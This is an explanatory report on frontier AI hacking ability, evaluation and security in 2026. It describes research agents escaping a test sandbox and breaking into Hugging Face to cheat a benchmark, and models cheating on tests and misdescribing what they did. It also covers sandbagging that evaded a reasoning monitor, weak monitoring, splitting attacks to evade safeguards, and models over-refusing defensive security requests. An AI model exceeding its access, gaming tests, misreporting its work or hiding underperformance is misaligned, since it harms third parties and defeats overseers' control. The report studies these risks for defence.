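The browser test is the strongest published evidence for the Critical rating. But it is very difficult for outsiders to check, because OpenAI withheld the product names and exploit details while the products' makers worked on fixes.

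### Irregular's results

OpenAI also gave Astra to Irregular, the testing firm that had considered the first High rating conservative. Irregular's largest test, FrontierCyber, gives models goals to reach on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The firm sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be.

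| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. The failures on the hardest tests seem more informative. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

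Astra did find serious zero-days. One let an attacker on the same network run commands on a server that used a popular open-source database. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Astra also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox for that challenge. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

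Irregular also tested longer attacks and individual skills. In CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had completed no scenarios in February, Astra completed 9 of 10 at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts, up from 27% for Sol. In shorter exercises, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. Its success rate at avoiding detection was 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%.

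### Whether Astra meets the definition

Under the first part of OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can produce working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published results provide stronger evidence for some elements of this description than for others.

Astra clearly found zero-days and developed working exploits for them with almost no help. Its targets, the official release of a major browser and a hardened kernel, were real systems and hardened by any ordinary standard. Whether they were "critical" is more debatable, since neither is a power station or a bank, but hospitals and banks run on operating systems like the one Astra broke into.

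The evidence is weakest on the requirement of "many" systems, and OpenAI has never said how many would be enough. OpenAI describes two successes against hardened products. Sandbox Bench also used real software, but OpenAI doesn't rely on that software as a main line of defence. Irregular's findings cover more kinds of product, but Irregular says none was fully hardened.

OpenAI and Irregular may not disagree. OpenAI let Astra work for more than a day with dozens of helpers and web access, while Irregular kept its test environments off the public internet. They may also define "hardened" differently. Without product names or a shared definition, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

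Astra's scores on CyScenarioBench are relevant to the second part of the definition, new strategies for whole attacks. But the scores come from simulated scenarios, and Astra's middling record at avoiding detection is evidence against its meeting that part.

The rating is a reasonable extrapolation from the published evidence. OpenAI has shown that Astra can break some hardened systems and has inferred that it can break many. Browsers and kernels are among the best-defended software that most people use, so a model that can break both within two days would probably succeed against many less well-defended targets. Waiting for more successes would have meant treating Astra as High in the meantime.

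### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic faced a similar question but had no cyber threshold to compare its results with. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview still reported a large jump in hacking ability, and the company gave the model only to selected organisations.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark built on known flaws in real software, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash many of the machines running it. In the Linux kernel, it combined several flaws to take full control. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work, and attributed these skills to the model's general coding and reasoning ability.

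Anthropic also counted "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities in popular software. That figure deserves more caution than the individual cases because the company had not yet reported how many of the vulnerabilities had been confirmed. The same article suggests that the restricted release was partly a publicity stunt. By June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

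Lee and Brumley, who work outside Anthropic but used access it provided, confirmed the gap in the spring between Mythos Preview and public models on one benchmark, ExploitBench. In their main test, Mythos Preview ran its own code for 18 of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while none of the eight public models did so for any. GPT-5.5 did so once in a separate test, using OpenAI's own coding software.

A model's skill at finding vulnerabilities doesn't always improve along with its skill at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, got better at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A developer that tested only one skill could easily misjudge a model's cyber capabilities.

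### The UK institute's simulated networks

A real intrusion involves many steps on many machines, so AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The range has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In its first round of testing, described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

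Results have improved quickly. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Because versions of the same model can differ this much, a developer that tests an early version may underestimate the one it releases.

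By July, four publicly available closed models had finished The Last Ones, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The best two finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to release with open weights, finished once and reached step 17 on average.

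These networks are easier to attack than most well-run ones because nobody defends them, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers made sure there is a route to the end. AISI therefore concludes only that the models can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given them a way in. It says it can't be sure how Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended one.

Only a separate test for stealth reveals the effect of the missing defences. Irregular ran one and found that Astra had hardly improved at avoiding detection. AISI is building ranges with active defences.

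A low score is hard to interpret too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a model may stall because it can't hack the next machine or because it has lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem without changing the model.

### Too little computing time

A test can also stop too soon. When AISI measures long-term trends, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. On the ranges it allows 100 million tokens, and recent models were still making progress when they reached that limit. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A criminal group could afford many times that amount, so it could let a model keep working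 past the point where the test stops.

Models also stop before their budget runs out. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) gave two open-weight models up to 2,000 turns (one model response each) on each ExploitBench task. Without intervention, one of them, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, stopped early in 92.7% of runs, sometimes after writing that further progress was impossible.

The team then told the models to keep going and had them summarise their work whenever it grew too long. This helped, but if a model had written in a summary that a step was impossible, it tended to stop sooner after reading the summary and was less likely to complete that step later. Some of those steps turned out to be possible. Kang and colleagues had the models record such judgements as unproven, and restarted them from a summary when they kept trying to stop.

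On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited in at least one run, MiMo's score rose from 32.4% under the ordinary rules to 67.0%, so ordinary testing alone would have missed about half of its measured ability. The higher score beat GPT-5.5's 58.6% on the same flaws, though GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns.

More prompting doesn't always help. When Lee and Brumley nudged models during the test, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside V8's sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures became more frequent. Testers therefore have to try several set-ups for each model. A test may have understated a model's ability if the score is still climbing at the limit or if runs end with much of the budget unspent. OpenAI describes its results for Astra as a lower bound for similar reasons.

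### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

Models sometimes reach the answer by breaking the rules of the test. They search the internet for a published solution, for instance, or attack the software that runs the test. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute reports that every model it checked had tried this in cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. (The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were attempting ExploitGym.)

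Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable, because models often left out what they had done or described it as allowed. AISI's staff read through the transcripts with help from an AI monitor before they publish a score, and they believe that no successful cheating remains in their published results. They warn that this review takes time, and that developers' fast release schedules may not leave enough for it.

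The opposite problem is sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose so that its developer will think it harmless. To see whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide that it was underperforming, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost none from either model.

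OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was instructed to sandbag in the experiment, so the result isn't evidence that it would do so on its own. Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but this is only mildly reassuring because Anthropic also found the model unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

Sandbagging would only lower Astra's scores, so it can't account for the model's Critical rating in cyber. It is a greater risk when a model scores just below a threshold and its developer becomes less cautious as a result. OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement, partly based on tests like these.

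## Securing a cyber-capable model during training and testing

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability, and they run these tests on the company's own network. If the model gets out of the test environment, it can attack other people's systems.

Someone could also steal the model by copying its weights, the files that store its trained parameters. The thief can then run the model on private machines and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can't block the thief's requests or close an account.

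The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed that a model escaping from a test is a real danger. There is less public evidence about model theft, although developers now cite it as a reason for delaying their work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that the company never meant to release. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of the other agents ran on Sol.

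The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared server inside OpenAI that supplied software packages. On 8 July, agents got onto the public internet through that server, and they went on to exploit a zero-day in it. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left publicly exposed. Over the next three days, agents used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of the servers that process its datasets. They gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to customers was small. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents opened five customer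 datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the compromise, and AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police. The attack had spread over a weekend, so the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

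When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI found out on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, when the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. The agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris released his worm on purpose, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to leave the sandbox, so intent would probably be hard to prove.

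### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to cheat on a test, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

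The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the correct answer by cheating, but some had read online that the grader also checked whether a model had used the intended flaw. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's own grader didn't perform.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Another paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A third posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The agents didn't reliably distrust instructions from each other.

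OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't allowed to see. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Such rewards make the behaviour more likely, and OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the research model's training runs.

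The research model had also trained during a period when agents had found an unintended way to exchange messages and reach the internet. An insecure training environment can therefore make a model more inclined to break out of later ones, which is a good reason to secure training as carefully as testing.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
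|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package server | Staff rebuilt the server, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
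| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials linked to the server | Staff stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert is the most troubling because the detection system worked and a person looked at the evidence, but staff seem to have treated the activity as a fault in a test rather than an attack in progress. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and it is writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a shutdown.

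OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at its offices for six days: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). But OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All four warnings in the table fall outside those dates, so the public account of how OpenAI handled them comes mainly from the company's own report.

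Other developers disclosed similar incidents that summer. According to Axios, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports Meta's disclosure that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its environment. Meta's case shows that a developer also has to worry about security at the firms it hires. In August, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to its outside testers for the riskier evaluations.

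### Isolation, network limits and encryption

Before July, a single shared server was enough to connect OpenAI's sandboxes to the outside world. The company now assumes that a model will sometimes break through one barrier, so its new design puts independent barriers behind the first.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the host computer more strongly than an ordinary container does. The company is removing shared services where it can and isolating the rest. It has also reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that remain active even when nobody needs them.

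OpenAI now limits network traffic with two separate layers, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. Work that OpenAI considers high-risk can't reach the internet directly or through another service, although some tasks may use a store of cached web pages. OpenAI is also designing the boundaries so that programs running inside can't change them.

These limits hinder research because many tasks require installing software or looking something up. OpenAI reports that the new standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and in mid-August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new environments. Researchers will be tempted to ask for exceptions. A developer can check whether exceptions are weakening the limits by counting how many it grants and by having its own models regularly attack the boundaries, as OpenAI is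 starting to do.

Encrypting stored model weights makes a stolen copy useless without the key. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the research model, restricted access to it and removed the available copies from their original locations. On 7 August it announced stronger weight protection and encryption for its more capable models in general, but gave no details.

Encryption helps much less while a model is running, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. An intruder who controls that computer, or who has the key, may still be able to take them. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and reached a service that stored passwords and keys. The keys to a model's weights should therefore be somewhere its test environment can't reach.

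A thief also has to get the model's weights out of the network. The weights of a large model are very large files, so an unusual amount of outgoing data is one of the better signs of theft. OpenAI's new network controls monitor for it, but they would be less likely to catch someone who copied the files slowly or an employee with legitimate access.

### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI monitored some internal work before the incident, but not every training or test run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers any use with tools.

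The system first runs lightweight detectors on the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more compute and read the model's reasoning and sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

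If both steps take the full time, an agent could keep going for about an hour after the system first flags it. That would have been fast enough in July, when the attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days. A faster model would leave less room for error. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The most useful part of the new rule is that it makes doubt a reason to stop a test. In June, the on-call staff saw strange behaviour and let the test continue. Staff may stop following the rule after repeated false alarms, so a developer should track how often they override an alert and whether they were right to do so.

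When OpenAI monitors inference (running a model, as opposed to training it), the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used. A test that needs 1,000 processors would need roughly 200 more, though the share varies a lot between jobs. That is expensive, but it would probably cost less than another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is believable, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack in detail, and the next incident may look different. A model could also conceal its intentions, as Astra did when instructed to in OpenAI's sandbagging experiment. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps as of July.

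Even when a hacking test has to run without the customer safeguards, a developer can keep a monitor on that checks only for attempts to escape the test environment. OpenAI replayed runs from July and found that its reviewing model, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in those runs.

### Follow-up tests on Astra

OpenAI also tested whether its next model would behave the same way. It used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build honeypots, which are simulated environments with tempting targets outside the assigned task. A model could work on the task honestly or attack the surrounding infrastructure to get the answer.

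GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the infrastructure in 56% of the tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never did, and that it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. The company had strengthened its alignment training between the two models. In another test, a reviewing model refused to approve an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

The large difference between the models is good evidence of improvement. It is weaker evidence that Astra is safe, partly because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests. If a model attacks the infrastructure in 1% of runs, a set of 100 tests would show no attacks about 37% of the time, but 10,000 similar tasks run later would produce about 100 attacks on average.

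The tests also cover a failure that OpenAI already knew about, so Astra might do well on honeypots that resemble the July incident and still misbehave in some other way. It might recognise an artificial test and act more carefully. Small changes in the set-up can also have a large effect. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when tests used the instructions and software from its public products. That is encouraging for customers, but a good result in one set-up may not carry over to another.

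### Pausing training

A developer that doubts its safeguards can stop making the model more capable until they improve. After the incident, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then reviewed each job to decide which could resume. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest run for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had made them more urgent.

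Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, though no similar incident had prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic wants the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

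The best argument for a pause is that engineers can't easily rebuild a network while thousands of agents are using it, and it is safer to finish the work before training a model that might be able to defeat the old defences. Amodei also hopes that visible restraint will put pressure on competitors. He thinks an outright stop is neither feasible nor desirable, but he would like the law to allow pauses. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei would rather block training until safeguards catch up than limit computing power, because blocking training rewards companies for building safer technology.

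The main drawback is lost time against competitors. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. In a July letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow down together. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support preparing for a joint slowdown but warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and other benefits.

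A pause by one company does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay in December and estimated that it would postpone those capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That seems plausible, since Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't stopped. The delay is easier to defend as time for security work, and six weeks could be well worth it if Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal at the end.

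Outsiders will struggle to tell whether that has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The blog also notes that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month to protect its weights. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less newsworthy but the delay more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

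Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by stating what must change before training begins and letting someone else check. It already has evaluators from METR and other organisations inside the company with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". They could confirm the dates and inspect the security work, if they can see enough of it. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not fully kept their promise of such access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

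## Writing rules for what users may do

A usage policy is the part of a developer's contract that sets out what customers may do with a model. For cyber work, it has to settle which acts the developer bans outright, which it allows with permission from a system's owner, what proof of permission it will accept, and who is responsible for what users of a customer's product do. The wording also matters for training because, according to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, developers usually start from a detailed written policy when they train a model to refuse requests.

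### The cyber clauses of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed. Its section "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems Without Authorization" bars customers from looking for vulnerabilities, bypassing security controls or building tools for breaking into many systems without the owner's agreement. The bans on malware and on denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, don't include this condition. But the section ends by exempting research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Permission can come from a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Read literally, the exemption also covers malware written for an authorised test.

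The exemption applies only to that section. Anthropic bans phishing and other fraud in a different section, with no exception for hired testers, who often send fake phishing messages to a client's staff. Anthropic probably doesn't mean to stop those tests, but a careful tester would have to ask. In a section on critical infrastructure, Anthropic bans helping to disrupt power grids or medical devices, even with permission.

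Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy covered hacking in only a few lines under privacy and identity. Anthropic added a separate section in September 2025, citing the growing abilities of AI agents and the risk of malware and large-scale abuse. The latest version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy changes. That version added a reference to Anthropic's programme of adjusted safeguards for vetted security professionals.

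OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, address hacking in one line, which bans "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including "malicious or abusive cyber activity". Because the ban covers only "another's" system, owners may test their own, but the line does not expressly permit testing by someone they hire. OpenAI used the same wording in late 2025, after it had merged its rules into one set for all products. The 2026 revision mostly changed other rules, such as those on government customers and on training rival models.

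Customers who join OpenAI's vetted-access programme must also accept its Cyber Abuse Policy, which exists in two wordings. The contract terms, which appear in English on the Malay-language application page, *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, forbid a list of acts including credential theft, malware and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next). They exempt authorised testing and malware analysis, as long as the work doesn't "provide actionable assistance for abuse". OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, has no such list and defines abuse as compromising a system, including dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

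The two wordings could lead to different conclusions about a tester who writes a working exploit with the client's written consent. The help page allows this, but under the contract terms, OpenAI could argue that the exploit is actionable assistance, since anyone who got hold of it could use it. Using the same definition in both places would remove the doubt.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates "spam, phishing, or malware" or disrupts other people's infrastructure, and it doesn't mention the owner's permission. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, so a tester with a signed contract still depends on Google's discretion. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the December 2024 revision as introducing no new rules. Google has separate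 arrangements for defenders, such as Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives trusted partners, including governments and healthcare providers, early access to advanced models.

A short clause is harder to evade because it has no list of banned acts for users to search for gaps. But testers need a written statement that their work is allowed, which they can show to their own lawyers, and only Anthropic gives one to every customer.

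### Proof of permission

Customers can accept a usage policy without proving anything. They decide for themselves whether a job is within the rules, and the developer may never learn who owns the system involved.

Developers ask for evidence when a customer wants looser safeguards. For offensive work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires a company's in-house testers to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must supply, among other things, a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.

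Such papers show that the applicant does authorised work in general, but they can't show that the login server in a later request belongs to a client. OpenAI's contract terms deal with this gap through liability. The customer guarantees that its application is accurate, takes responsibility for everything done with its credentials, and must cover other people's losses, without the usual cap, if it breaks the terms. That won't deter a criminal with forged papers, but it gives a real firm a strong reason to supervise its staff. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the vetting checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

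Anthropic bans extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks even for vetted customers, whatever proof they provide. The ban on denial-of-service attacks is stricter than Anthropic's general policy, which seems to exempt owners who overload their own servers as a test.

### Products built on a model

Anthropic applies its policy even to people who have no contract with it, such as the users of another firm's security scanner that runs on an Anthropic model. It also holds customers responsible for what the agents they build do through connected tools.

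According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can lose access because of one user's suspicious activity, unless it has given each user a separate identifier. OpenAI also advises firms to check each sensitive action an agent proposes against the agreed scope of the work, and to block the action if nobody can check it.

Since November 2026, a company has needed OpenAI's approval to run a service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An application that only uses a model to power its own features doesn't need approval. A data-analytics firm may therefore need approval or not, depending on how directly its customers can access the model.

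Looser safeguards don't automatically pass from a vetted firm to its customers. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak access in customer-facing products and refers firms that want to offer them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic approves each service individually, and so far accepts applications only for services whose customers can't prompt the model or see its raw output.

### Rules by topic

A usage policy governs what people do, but a model has to respond to requests, so the developer needs a rule that a model or a filter can apply to a message.

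The simplest rule bans topics, and Google's clause on phishing and malware comes close to that. Anthropic's real-time safeguards used a finer version in July 2026. They blocked activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and "high risk dual use" activities that have legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities.

Topic rules are easy to write, and a user can't get around them by claiming a good purpose. Their main fault is that they burden defenders, who use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured this burden with 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about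 hardening systems and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware. The models seem to have learned something like a topic rule, whatever their developers' policies said.

A developer can ease the burden on defenders by banning acts instead of subjects. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to "create or distribute" malware, which leaves them free to study it. Google's ban on content that "facilitates" malware is vaguer, because a detailed analysis might also help someone write a better version. Vetted access also helps, but a defender responding to an attack may not be able to wait days for approval.

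### Rules by stated intent

Rules can also depend on the user's stated purpose. This lets a model help a security tester and refuse an attacker who asks for the same thing. In a chat, a rule about authorisation usually becomes a rule about stated purpose, because the model has only the user's claim to have permission.

Users can lie about their purpose and their authority. In an example from the content-based framework, a user asks a model to collect files that look like stored passwords from a company's cloud storage and then erase the logs. Three leading models refused when the request began by stating a malicious purpose and complied when it didn't. Explanations don't reliably help honest users either. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, telling the model that the user had authority for the task made refusals more common.

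The best answer to the objection is to give admissions of bad intent more weight than assurances of good intent, since anyone can offer assurances but hardly anyone makes a false admission. Anthropic's ban on "stated malicious intent", which applies even to vetted customers, relies on this difference. It will catch only careless criminals, but it hardly hinders defenders. The framework is right that the models were inconsistent when they changed their answer, but their mistake was helping with the second request rather than refusing the first.

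### Rating the content of a request

The framework, developed mainly by researchers at Irregular, rates requests by what the answer would do and ignores stated intent. Security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them on a draft set of scales. They then looked for pairs of requests with identical ratings that a sensible policy might treat differently, and revised the scales until they found no obvious pairs, which left five scales.

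| Dimension | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | The expected harm if the user meant to attack | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The security expertise in a correct answer | Non-expert to ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve protection | Negligible to essential |
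| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such a request | Extremely rare to extremely common |

A model can contribute more to an attack as a user asks it to do more. Checking a private program for unused code contributes nothing. Checking it for common security flaws contributes minimally, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes meaningfully. If the model must also find vulnerable targets and run the exploits against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack.

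An answer's value to an attacker depends on how much it raises the chance of success and how much harm would follow. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much it raises the chance of success, since a model adds more by doing the hard part of a job than the easy part. Offensive Risk covers the harm. An answer's value to defenders depends on how much it helps and how many honest users need it. Complexity also matters for defenders, because an expert-level answer helps those who lack the expertise.

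Each developer turns the ratings into a decision with its own decision tree, written to suit its tolerance for risk. The framework includes three examples. The permissive tree allows a request with a meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant defensive benefit. The strictest tree blocks the same request, and the middle tree allows it if honest users make such requests fairly often and blocks it if they rarely do. The strictest tree also blocks requests to review a company's domain name settings, and by the framework's own account it would block many useful requests.

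The ratings depend on judgement. Even experienced raters disagreed about how much expertise some tasks need, and their estimates of frequency reflected where they had worked. The scales also don't distinguish explaining an action from carrying it out, which matters once a model can run commands.

A more serious objection is that an attacker can split harmful work into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI describes a Korean-language malware operation whose requests, including some about browser extensions and cryptocurrency wallets, could in many cases have come from an ordinary programmer. OpenAI closed the accounts and found no evidence that its models had provided abilities beyond what was already public. The framework acknowledges the same weakness when it discusses GTG-1002, an AI-assisted espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, and calls rating single requests necessary but not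 sufficient.

Splitting an attack across several requests also defeats topic and intent rules if a developer applies them one message at a time. The activity is still prohibited, because a usage policy covers the whole operation, but the violation is harder to notice, so the developer also has to look across requests and accounts. Rating single requests still has some value against beginners, who may not know how to divide an attack and combine the results.

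### Four requests under three rules

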